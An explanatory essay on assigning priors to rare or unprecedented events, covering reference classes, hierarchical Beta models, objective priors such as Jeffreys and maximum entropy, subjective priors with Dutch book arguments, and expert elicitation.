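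Kahneman's best-known example comes from his time on a team writing a school textbook. The team expected to finish in about two years. Then a member, Seymour Fox, recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years. In an account published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke. He claims only that the outside view will give a roughly correct estimate if the reference class is properly chosen.

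Planners have since adopted the method. *The outside view* describes how decision makers have used Bent Flyvbjerg's database of major projects to adjust cost estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference classes alongside their traditional methods. Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, also advises forecasters to start with a base rate and then adjust it for the specifics of the case.

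### Rival classes

Yudkowsky, in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, accepts the evidence for predicting routine tasks from past cases. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They said they had usually finished earlier essays one day before the deadline too. Anyone predicting when a student will finish the next essay could use that answer and ignore the student's plans, because the past cases are numerous and resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other.

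Yudkowsky denies that this success carries over to events without close precedents, where each side can choose a class that gives the answer it wants. He calls this "reference class tennis". His main example is a dispute over self-improving AI. One participant classed it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with past accelerations in growth, such as farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have offered the origin of life as a third class. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled their chosen class. He prefers to reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

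Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a base rate. He regarded the outside and inside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views use surface features whose value is widely known, while inside views use more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted both sides to compare how reliable their concepts had been in the past. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much they reveal about the new case. For contact with aliens, Hanson thought earlier contacts between societies were the obvious reference class, but Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extrapolate a trend towards more peaceful contacts as technology advances.

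Yudkowsky is right that four past accelerations provide much weaker evidence than hundreds of essays. But causal reasoning also requires judgment about which causes matter, and a vague prediction is little help to someone who must set an insurance premium or decide whether to launch. If several classes are defensible, an analyst can at least calculate the answer for each before favouring one. If the answers vary widely, that is a reason not to be confident in the estimate from any single class.

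### Hierarchical models

When several classes have usable records, the analyst can also measure how much their rates differ. A hierarchical model treats each class's rate as a draw from a common distribution. The analyst estimates that distribution from all the classes together and uses it as the prior for a new class's rate.

Suppose five families of rockets have each flown 100 times, with 1, 2, 2, 6 and 9 failures. The average failure rate, m, is 4%. The variance of the five observed rates is 0.00115, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. If every family had a true rate of 4%, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.04 × 0.96/100, or 0.00038. Subtracting this from the observed variance leaves about 0.00077 for real differences between families, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points.

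A Beta(a, b) distribution with mean m has a variance of m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). For a mean of 4% and a variance of 0.00077, a + b is about 49, so the prior for a new family is roughly Beta(2, 48). The 500 earlier flights count as only about 50 flights of the new rocket, because the families differ so much.

The table below gives the chance of failure on the new rocket's next flight. The first method uses Laplace's rule without data from the other families. The second counts all earlier flights as flights of the new rocket.

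| New rocket's record | Own record only | All flights pooled | Hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flights yet | 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| No failures in 10 flights | 8.3% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| One failure in 10 flights | 16.7% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| No failures in 100 flights | 1.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The measured spread between families determines how quickly the hierarchical estimate moves from the broad class's base rate towards the new rocket's own record. If the families had differed no more than chance would explain, a + b would be infinite and the new rocket's flights would not change the estimate. Wider differences would make a + b smaller, so the estimate would move towards the new record after fewer flights.

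Combining records in this way is especially useful after an early accident. When Feynman wrote, NASA had lost one Shuttle in 25 missions, a raw frequency of 4%, well above the eventual 1.5%. *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* warns that raw frequencies can overstate the risk at this stage. It also reports that Bayesian estimates from simple inputs agreed well with those from complex engineering models.

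The analyst still has to choose the families and assume that, before looking at the records, there was no reason to expect any one of them to be safer than the others. NASA's managers would have rejected that assumption for a crewed vehicle, and the calculation cannot show whether they would have been right. The analyst could add crewed flight to the model as a variable, but estimating its effect would require a record of crewed flights.

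Five families also give only a rough estimate of the spread. Without the family that failed nine times, the mean failure rate falls to 2.75% and a + b rises from about 49 to 118, so new data would change the estimate less. A fuller model would put a prior on a and b and average over their possible values, but with so few families, that prior would affect the result too.

The method also needs some recorded failures. If none of the five families had ever failed, the mean and the spread would both be zero. Every value of a + b would satisfy the equation, so the records would not determine a prior. The analyst could add more distant classes, such as aircraft or power stations, until some failures appeared. Otherwise the prior must come from something other than a reference class.

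## Priors derived from rules

When no suitable reference class exists, objective Bayesians derive the prior from a formal rule. Semkow (2023) writes in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* that independent observers who all apply a recognised principle will arrive at the same prior. Statisticians usually call these priors noninformative, although Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, assume that the term has no unique meaning.

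### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule, indifference, gives each of k possibilities a probability of 1/k. By symmetry, if nothing distinguishes the possibilities, swapping their labels should leave their probabilities unchanged, and only equal probabilities meet that condition. For an unknown chance p, the rule leads to the flat prior that Laplace used, Beta(1, 1).

Bayes used the same prior, perhaps for a different reason. The historian Stephen Stigler argues that Bayes started from counts of events, which people can observe, and assumed that every count from 0 to n was equally probable before the trials began. A flat prior has this consequence. Averaging the probability of r events over it gives

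n!/[r!(n − r)!] × r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

whatever r is. Conversely, if the counts are equally probable for every n, the prior must be flat. Bayes himself seems to have had doubts about the assumption, and the textbook section *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood* suggests that they were part of the reason his paper did not appear in his lifetime.

The principle can give different answers when people list the possibilities differently. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from Glenn Shafer about life around the star Sirius. The probability of life is 1/2 if the possibilities are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets. Kass and Wasserman think this is rarely a serious problem in practice, because scientists can judge which list is suitable. That judgment is harder for an unprecedented event, since people who disagree about its probability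 may also disagree about what the possibilities are.

### The cube factory

The same difficulty arises for quantities that vary continuously. In *Laws and Symmetry*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. A flat prior on edge length gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. Such a cube has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so a flat prior on area gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so a flat prior on volume gives 1/8. Ada and Byron disagreed about the quiet decade for the same reason.

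One could answer that we need to know more about the factory. Van Fraassen objects that the principle of indifference was supposed to provide a prior when we lack that knowledge. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, says the difficulty is explaining which similarities between propositions should give them equal probability.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré and, later, Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by asking which changes leave a problem essentially the same. Changing the unit of length seems to be one of them. If centimetres and inches must give the same answer, the prior density for a length l must be proportional to 1/l, just as the same requirement gave 1/λ for a rate. The probability of an interval then depends only on the ratio of its endpoints. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that the edge is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or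 63%. Their faces have areas between 1 and 9 cm², and the chance that a face is at most 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, also 63%.

This works only if the range excludes zero. In the original factory, the edges can be arbitrarily short, so 1/l has infinite weight near zero and the question has no answer. The same problem arises with an unprecedented event, because its chance can also be arbitrarily close to zero.

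Some problems also have more than one quantity whose unit could be considered irrelevant, and the choice between them changes the answer. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. Applying the 1/l prior to the amount of water gives log 1.8/log 9, or 27%. Applying it to the ratio of wine to water, which lies between 1/9 and 9, gives 50%. Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the contradiction returns in this way.

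The approach does better when geometry determines the symmetries. Suppose a needle is dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If its angle and the distance from its centre to the nearest line are both uniformly distributed, it crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%, and experiments agree closely. Assuming instead that the needle's extent perpendicular to the lines is uniform, from zero to its full length, gives 25%. But that assumption would become false if the lines were rotated, whereas a uniform angle would stay uniform.

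Jaynes accepted that the wine and water problem remained ambiguous. He wrote that "complete ignorance" was too vague to determine a prior, and that one had to specify which changes to the problem left it equivalent. Van Fraassen replied that any such specification is a substantive assumption about the world and may be wrong. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* considers the matter undecided, because nobody has proved that a consistent mathematical version of the principle exists or that none can.

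### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior whichever variable one starts from. The prior density is proportional to √I(p), where I(p) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data will on average distinguish p from nearby values.

For r events in n trials, the logarithm of the likelihood is r log p + (n − r) log(1 − p), plus a constant. Its second derivative is −r/p² − (n − r)/(1 − p)². Reversing the sign and replacing r with its expected value, np, gives the Fisher information:

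I(p) = n/p + n/(1 − p) = n/[p(1 − p)]

Since n is a constant, the prior is proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)], which is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

Now suppose that someone describes the same chance with another variable, φ. Differentiating twice with respect to φ produces a factor of (dp/dφ)², along with a term that averages to zero. Taking the square root gives

√I(φ) = √I(p) × |dp/dφ|

This is also the standard formula for converting a density over p into a density over φ, so applying the rule to φ gives the same prior as applying it to p and converting the result.

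For example, let φ be an angle between 0° and 90° with p = sin²φ. Then (dp/dφ)² = 4p(1 − p), so I(φ) = 4n, which is constant, and the Jeffreys prior is flat over the angle. Chances below 1% correspond to angles below 5.74°, which make up 6.4% of the range. Direct calculation from Beta(1/2, 1/2) gives the same weight.

On the angle scale, the likelihood has nearly the same shape and width wherever it peaks, so a flat prior favours no particular result. In this sense, the prior can be called noninformative. The statisticians George Box and George Tiao used this argument to justify Jeffreys's rule. The argument relies on an approximation that is good in large samples but poor when there are few events.

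Jeffreys's rule doesn't solve the cube factory problem as stated, because it requires a likelihood, which depends on how the cubes are measured. The rule gives a prior that is flat over length if the measurement error has the same spread for every length, and one that is flat over volume if the error has the same spread for every volume.

### Reference priors

In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that leaves the most for the data to teach. He and James Berger later developed the idea. Let f(p) be the prior density and f(p | x) the posterior density after data x. The information gained is

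∫ f(p | x) log[f(p | x)/f(p)] dp

An analyst who has not yet seen the data can average this gain over the results that the prior predicts. For a large number of trials n, the average is approximately

½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ f(p) log[√J(p)/f(p)] dp

where J(p) is the Fisher information from one trial. Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is largest when f(p) is proportional to √J(p). For a single unknown chance, Bernardo's method therefore leads back to Beta(1/2, 1/2). The large number of trials matters here. With a small fixed number, the prior that maximises the gain puts all its weight on a few separate values of p.

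Reference priors can differ from Jeffreys's when there are several unknown quantities. Suppose a laboratory measures each of many objects twice to estimate the variance of its measuring error, which is the same for all of them. The objects' sizes are also unknown. If the laboratory applies Jeffreys's square-root formula to all the unknowns at once, its estimate of the variance approaches half the true value as the number of objects grows. A reference prior that treats the variance as the quantity of interest and the sizes as secondary gives an estimate that approaches the true value. Jeffreys had noticed this kind of failure with his formula and treated the two kinds of quantity separately, which leads to the same prior. But with more unknowns, the reference prior generally depends on how the analyst ranks them by importance.

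### Maximum entropy

Jaynes wanted a rule that could also use partial information. He proposed choosing, from all the distributions that agree with what one knows, the one with the greatest entropy. For possibilities with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the entropy is

−Σ πᵢ log πᵢ

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, so maximising it avoids claiming more than one knows. With no constraints, this gives every outcome the same probability. If one knows the average of some quantity x, the probability of outcome i is proportional to exp(cxᵢ), where xᵢ is the value of x in that outcome and the constant c is chosen to give x the known average.

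If an engineer knows only that the expected rate of an event is one per 100 years, the maximum-entropy prior is proportional to exp(−100λ), where λ is the rate and entropy is measured relative to a flat density over λ. In the formula for a Poisson process, this prior adds one virtual event and 100 quiet years to the record. Semkow compared several priors for a detector that had recorded no counts, and the maximum-entropy prior had the smallest bias and the lowest risk. He noted that it also contained the most information, which helps to explain the result. The prior would be badly wrong if the engineer's expected rate were badly wrong.

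Kass and Wasserman report several objections by the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, one of which is that maximising entropy can conflict with Bayes' rule. Someone who knows only that the expected roll of a die is 3.5 would maximise entropy by giving each face a probability of 1/6. If they then learned that the roll was odd, Bayes' rule would give 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. But maximising entropy again, with the expected value still at 3.5 and the odd roll as a second constraint, would give them probabilities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

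Like indifference, the method depends on how one lists the possibilities. For a continuous quantity such as λ, one must choose a base density for measuring the entropy, which Kass and Wasserman consider almost as hard as choosing a prior. If the engineer used 1/λ as the base, the resulting prior would have infinite weight near zero.

### The Haldane prior

The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. It is Beta(0, 0), so it adds no virtual events or non-events, and the posterior mean equals the observed frequency r/n. Jaynes derived it from an invariance argument. The prior is flat over the logarithm of the odds (p/(1 − p)), so multiplying the odds by a constant doesn't change it. Haldane's rule of succession, which gives separate weight to the possibility that a regularity has no exceptions, is a different proposal.

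The Haldane prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is infinite. One event and one non-event are enough to make the posterior proper. But after n trials without an event, the posterior is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p, which still has infinite weight near p = 0. Like 1/λ, the prior therefore fails when no events have been recorded.

Replacing Beta(0, 0) with a proper prior such as Beta(0.001, 0.001) does not help much. Kerman (2011) points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that after a single trial without the event, an analyst using such a prior can be nearly certain that the event's chance is almost zero. He considers this conclusion far too strong for a supposedly noninformative prior.

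### Half the weight above one half

The uniform prior, the Jeffreys prior and Kerman's Beta(1/3, 1/3), which he calls "neutral", are all symmetric, so each puts half its weight on chances above 50%. The table shows where else they place their weight.

| Prior | Weight below one in a million | Weight below 1% | Weight above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.0001% | 1% | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.06% | 6.4% | 50% |
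| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.6% | 12.2% | 50% |

A symmetric prior gives even odds that an event happens in more than half of all trials, which few people would accept for a reactor meltdown or a new side effect. Kerman argues that a default prior should be symmetric because it has to work equally well for events and non-events. An analyst who counts the patients harmed by a drug should reach the same conclusion as one who counts the patients unharmed. He agrees that a symmetric prior is no longer the best choice once the analyst knows that the rate should be, say, about one in 1,000.

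The weight above 50% matters less than it seems to, because a few trials without an event remove most of it. After three such trials, the probability that the chance exceeds 50% is only 2% under the neutral prior and 6% under the uniform prior. The differences between the priors near zero last much longer, as in the example of 800 quiet years.

### The stopping rule

The Fisher information depends on how the investigators planned to collect their data, and so does the Jeffreys prior. The derivation above assumed that they fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose instead that they continue until the first event and then stop. The expected number of non-events before it is (1 − p)/p, so the Fisher information becomes

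1/p² + 1/[p(1 − p)] = 1/[p²(1 − p)]

The Jeffreys prior is now proportional to 1/[p√(1 − p)], which is Beta(0, 1/2).

Jeffreys' rule can give different priors for the same failure rate, depending on when the testing was planned to stop. Two engineers, for example, each test a valve 100 times and see it fail only on the last test. One had planned to run 100 tests, so her posterior mean for the failure rate p is 1.5/101, or 1.5%. The other had planned to stop at the first failure, so his is 1/100.5, or 1.0%. The likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)⁹⁹ in both cases, so they would have reached the same posterior if they had started with the same prior. Many Bayesians object that the engineers' intentions provide no information about the valve.

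The second engineer has no usable posterior while he is still waiting for the first failure, because Beta(0, 1/2) has infinite weight near zero. This is awkward for unprecedented events, since people often watch for an event without having decided when to stop. Kahrimanis (2002), in *Objectively derived default "prior" depends on stopping rule*, accepts dependence on the stopping rule as a legitimate feature of a prior derived from the experiment. He acknowledges that the stopping rule can be debatable if an experiment ended because money ran out or people quarrelled, and suggests that an approximate prior would usually be adequate.

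### Which prior should be the default?

Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen favour the uniform prior. According to Kerman, they have criticised Beta priors with a or b below 1, using examples in which the prior has too much influence on the posterior. If such a prior has an infinite peak at zero, the posterior keeps that peak when no events have been recorded.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) also compares the priors with the rule of three, a standard non-Bayesian result that gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit for an event's chance after n trials without the event. Among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with this rule. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) extends the case to trials with more than two possible outcomes. He argues that two priors proposed by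 objective Bayesians are inadequate when some outcomes have zero counts, and that there is no need to abandon the uniform prior. He attributes the uniform prior to Jeffreys, who did not always use the rule now named after him.

Kerman thinks a prior should lead to roughly even posterior odds that the true chance is above or below the observed frequency, once some events have occurred. With one event in 40 trials, the probability that the true chance exceeds 1/40 is 37% under the Haldane prior, 51% under the neutral prior, 57% under the Jeffreys prior and 73% under the uniform prior. More trials don't remove the imbalance if the number of events stays the same. With one event under the uniform prior, the probability rises from 59% with three trials towards 74% as the number of trials grows.

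The value of 1/3 comes from an approximation. The median of a Beta(a, b) distribution is roughly (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3). Starting from a symmetric Beta(a, a) prior, the posterior median after r events in n trials is therefore about

(r + a − 1/3)/(n + 2a − 2/3)

which equals r/n when a = 1/3.

This argument does not apply when r = 0, because the true chance cannot be below an observed frequency of zero. Kerman says that with no events, the posterior's percentiles are essentially arbitrary unless the prior is at least somewhat informative. He regards the rule of three as a convention too, so he would not accept agreement with it as evidence for the uniform prior. Therefore, neither side can use the data to justify its choice of a when the event has never happened.

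A cautious analyst might choose the uniform prior because it gives the highest estimates of the three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this kind of caution may backfire when someone uses the estimate in a later decision. A regulator who overestimates a drug's rare side effect, for example, may keep patients on a more dangerous treatment. Winkler and his coauthors advise analysts to be candid and put all the available information into the prior.

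### The case for a common rule

Jeffreys at first claimed much more for objective priors than he did later. In 1931 he wrote that, on given data, a proposition has only one probability and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By the 1950s he was comparing the choice of prior to the choice of units of measurement, which scientists could settle by international agreement. He replied "but who needs a definition?" when the subjectivist Leonard Savage remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing".

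Using a conventional prior makes results easier to compare. If two laboratories report different estimates from the same prior and the same type of experiment, the difference must come from their data. Conventional units also make results easier to compare, but a length in feet converts exactly into metres, whereas two priors can give different probabilities for the same event. An insurer has to use one of them to set a premium.

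Some defenders cite these priors' performance over repeated use. Ideally, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. For one-sided intervals, the gap between the actual percentage and 95% shrinks in proportion to 1/√n under most priors, where n is the sample size. In 1963 B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed that it shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the Jeffreys prior, so a hundred times as much data reduces the gap about a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

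That result concerns large samples. For rare events, Kerman notes that the coverage of 95% intervals can fall to about 80% under the uniform prior and 85% under the Jeffreys and neutral priors. Coverage falls further if the interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end and the true chance is extremely small. With 1,000 trials and a true chance below about one in 40,000, the record will nearly always contain no events, and such an interval under the uniform prior then lies entirely above the true value. Kerman replies that average performance over many studies matters more than the worst case. But that average depends on how common very small chances are among those studies, which is itself a prior judgment. Kass and Wasserman consider Jeffreys's rules reasonable for large samples but think it "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution" for small ones.

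A fixed rule can also protect against people who choose a prior to get the answer they want. Kahrimanis imagines hikers betting on where a lost light beacon lies along a straight trail. They measure the angle of its flash from a watchtower, with an error that has the same spread at every angle, so his default prior is flat over the angle. One hiker argues that the prior should be flat over distance because of how the beacon was lost. Another suspects that someone invented the account of the loss to mislead the bettors, and keeps the default. Similar suspicions arise in medicine. Kerman says that even specifying an informative prior for a drug's side effects may be controversial. The drug's manufacturer has an interest in a prior that concentrates the side-effect rate near zero.

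The protection is weaker if analysts can choose the rule after seeing the data. When there have been no events, a manufacturer could switch from the uniform prior to the neutral one, which would cut its risk estimate by about two-thirds, and cite a published argument for the switch. A regulator could prevent this by naming the prior before the trial begins.

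## Priors set by judgment

Subjective Bayesians define a probability as one person's degree of belief, and they don't look for a rule that would give everyone the same prior. Frank Ramsey in England and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed this definition independently in the 1920s and 1930s, and Savage later built a theory of statistics on it. On this view, a probability needs no reference class, so an engineer can give a 2% probability to a meltdown in a type of reactor that nobody has yet built. In a 1974 preface quoted in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti wrote that it makes no difference whether we are uncertain about the future, a forgotten past or a calculation we have not bothered to do.

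The only requirement for a prior set by judgment is coherence, which means that a person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. They must lie between 0 and 1, anything certain must have a probability of 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of a meltdown at 20% is coherent as long as she gives 80% to no meltdown.

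### The Dutch book argument

The usual argument for coherence is that someone who bets according to incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose an engineer gives a 2% probability that the cause of a plant's next shutdown will be a pump fault, 3% that it will be a valve fault, but only 4% that it will be one or the other. If he prices bets by these beliefs, he will pay $2 and $3 for separate bets that each return $100, and sell the combined bet for $4. A bookmaker who trades all three with him makes $1 whatever the cause, because any payout on a separate bet cancels the payout on the combined one. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler example, in which someone who assigns 51% to both a statement and its denial will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return $1.

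*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (Pettigrew 2018) divides the Dutch Book argument into three premises. Under the first, Ramsey's Thesis, someone whose degree of belief in an event is c should pay any price below c × S for a bet that returns S if the event happens, and refuse any higher price.

Brian Hedden objects that people should choose whatever has the highest expected value according to their own beliefs, which can conflict with Ramsey's Thesis if those beliefs are incoherent. For example, a man might be 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. Under Ramsey's Thesis, he must be willing to sell a bet for £65 that pays the buyer £100 if it rains, because £65 is more than 60% of £100. But by his own beliefs, the expected value of selling is 0.6 × (65 − 100) + 0.2 × 65 = −£8, so Hedden would have him refuse.

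Pettigrew replies that Hedden's principle also has odd results. Suppose two people both assign zero probability to it not raining, but one assigns 1% to rain and the other 99%. Maximising expected value would require both to pay anything up to £100 for a bet that returns £100 if it rains. Pettigrew suggests allowing people to follow either principle, and counting beliefs as irrational if they even permit choices that are certain to lose. This weakens the first premise, but the argument then needs a stronger third premise.

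The second premise is the Dutch book theorem, which states that for any beliefs that break the axioms, there is a set of bets, each acceptable under Ramsey's Thesis, that together guarantee a loss. Critics accept the theorem because it is mathematics, but they question its significance. Hájek points out that a bookmaker could reverse all the bets and guarantee the engineer a gain of $1, which seems an equally good reason to be incoherent. He answers that people should accept bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones, so a coherent person would take a sure gain too. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

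The theorem also assumes that people who would accept each bet separately would accept them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would leave him without the fare.

The third premise, which Pettigrew calls the Domination Thesis, is that beliefs are irrational if they require choices certain to leave a person worse off than other available choices. Critics reply that a person with such beliefs may never suffer the loss, since she can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Someone who is 90% confident in a true but difficult mathematical theorem is also open to a sure loss, yet 90% may be what her evidence supports.

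Many defenders therefore use the bets to expose an inconsistency. The engineer values the same prospect at $5 when he considers the causes separately and at $4 when he considers them together. According to the encyclopedia, a version of this argument works, but only under idealised assumptions about how beliefs affect the value people place on bets. The engineer's mistake is still worth checking for, because people often give a list of specific causes a higher total probability than the general event. He could correct it by raising the 4% or lowering the other two figures, and coherence does not determine which.

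David Lewis devised a related argument for updating beliefs by Bayes' rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. If someone plans to revise her beliefs in any other way, a bookmaker who knows her plan can offer her bets before and after she learns something new that together guarantee she loses money.

### Exchangeability and the unknown chance

If all probabilities are degrees of belief, it is not obvious what the unknown chance p in a Beta prior could be. De Finetti's answer starts from exchangeability. A person judges a series of trials exchangeable if the probability she gives to any record of them depends only on how many events it contains, not on when they happened. W. E. Johnson had introduced the same condition in 1924.

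Under Laplace's rule, the order of events and non-events doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. The probability of an event, a non-event and then two more events is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. If the non-event comes last instead, the probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, which is also 1/20.

Suppose a safety officer considers the next n flights exchangeable. For each k from 0 to n, she has some probability that exactly k of them will have a fault. Given k, every order of faulty and fault-free flights is equally probable, as if she were drawing all the balls from an urn with k black balls and n − k white ones. Her beliefs are therefore the same as if someone had picked one of n + 1 urns, using her probabilities for k, and then emptied it one ball at a time. Zabell calls this result, which doesn't involve an unknown chance, the finite version of de Finetti's theorem.

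De Finetti proved the infinite version in 1931. If she would consider the flights exchangeable however long the series became, she must be certain that the frequency of faults will approach some limit, p. Her probability for a particular record with r faults in n flights must then have the form

∫ pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ f(p) dp

where f describes her beliefs about p. (If she gives positive probability to single values of p, a sum replaces part of the integral.) An analyst who assumed independent flights with a constant unknown chance and a prior f would use exactly the same formula. The safety officer can therefore use a Beta prior without believing that flights have objective chances, provided she thinks their order is irrelevant. If she expects a new aircraft's early flights to be riskier, the flights are not exchangeable for her and she needs a different model.

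Exchangeability does not determine f. For trials with three or more possible outcomes, Johnson also assumed that the probability of an outcome depends only on the number of trials and how often that outcome has occurred. If there are t possible outcomes and one has occurred m times in M trials, its probability on the next trial must then be (m + k)/(M + kt), where k can be any positive number. This k is the number of virtual events for each outcome, and it must still be chosen by judgment.

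### Fitting a prior to an expert's answers

To get a prior from an expert, an analyst usually asks about quantities the expert can picture and then fits a distribution to the answers. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback say they have found it relatively easy to get a mean and a high or low percentile.

One example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Before seeing any data on the new agent, an expert might use the same figure, 0.15%, as the mean of her prior for its risk. She might also be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%, five times that of the standard agent.

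Since the mean is a/(a + b), her first answer makes b about 666 times as large as a. The analyst then tries different values of a, for example in a spreadsheet, until 5% of the distribution lies above 0.75%. Winkler and his coauthors arrive at Beta(0.042, 27.96), which is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions among 28 patients.

The expert may know about thousands of patients who received the standard agent, but their weight in this prior depends on how much she thinks the new agent might differ from the standard one. If the analyst asked her how many patients her knowledge was equivalent to, she would have little to base an answer on. Nobody can observe 0.042 of a reaction, so she might prefer to think of one reaction among 667 patients. That prior has the same mean, but its 95th percentile is only 0.45%, and it has 24 times as many virtual events.

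A mean and a 95th percentile do not always determine a unique Beta prior either. If the mean stays at 0.15% and a increases from zero, the probability above 0.75% rises to about 5.9% and then falls, so it equals 5% at two values of a. The second solution is approximately Beta(0.224, 149).

| | Beta(0.042, 27.96) | Beta(0.224, 149) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 95th percentile | 0.75% | 0.75% |
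| Median | about 1 in 700 million | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Weight below one in a million | 66% | 15% |

The choice of prior affects later estimates. After 167 patients without a reaction, the mean would fall to 0.022% with the first prior and 0.071% with the second. Asking the expert for a median as well would help the analyst choose between them, because the expert may find a median of one in 700 million absurd for a drug of this kind.

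There may also be no Beta prior that fits an expert's answers. For example, no Beta distribution with a mean of 0.15% has a 95th percentile as high as 0.9%. An expert who gave both figures would have to reconsider one of them or use another family of distributions.

### How well experts judge extremes

These methods rely on people's ability to judge extreme percentiles, which the evidence suggests is poor. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked Harvard students for ranges they were 98% sure contained various unknown quantities. About 40% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of 2%. After the students saw their results and tried again, about 20% still fell outside.

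Specialists can be overconfident even in their own field. In a 1970s study by Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke, seven geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment on soft clay would collapse. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges did. If each range really had a 50% chance and the judgments were independent, all seven would miss only once in 128 attempts. But the engineers were judging the same embankment and may have shared misconceptions.

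Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, tests experts before combining their judgments. The experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities of interest and for test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. If an expert's percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Cooke scores each expert's accuracy as the probability that an accurate expert would miss these proportions by at least as much. He weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a threshold. If 8 of 20 answers lie outside an expert's 90% ranges, for example, she will have almost no influence, because an accurate expert would do that badly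 only about once in 2,400 tests.

*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) analysed studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions from their fields. Weighting experts by performance gave better predictions than weighting them equally. The experts also differed in accuracy by much more than chance would explain, which supports using test scores to weight them.

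But a few test questions are too few to check an expert's extreme percentiles. Suppose an expert's 99th percentiles are really 95th percentiles, so the truth exceeds them 5% of the time. She still has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without the truth exceeding any of them, compared with 82% for someone whose 99th percentiles are accurate. Forecasts of events that have never happened, such as a catastrophe from AI, cannot yet be scored.

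The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on a structured discussion instead of test scores. Experts first review the evidence and write down their own judgments, so that the most confident speaker doesn't influence everyone else's starting point. A facilitator fits distributions to the answers, shows them to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021) compared SHELF with Cooke's method and equal weighting in an elicitation for a clinical trial. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, though the study tested only one group of experts.

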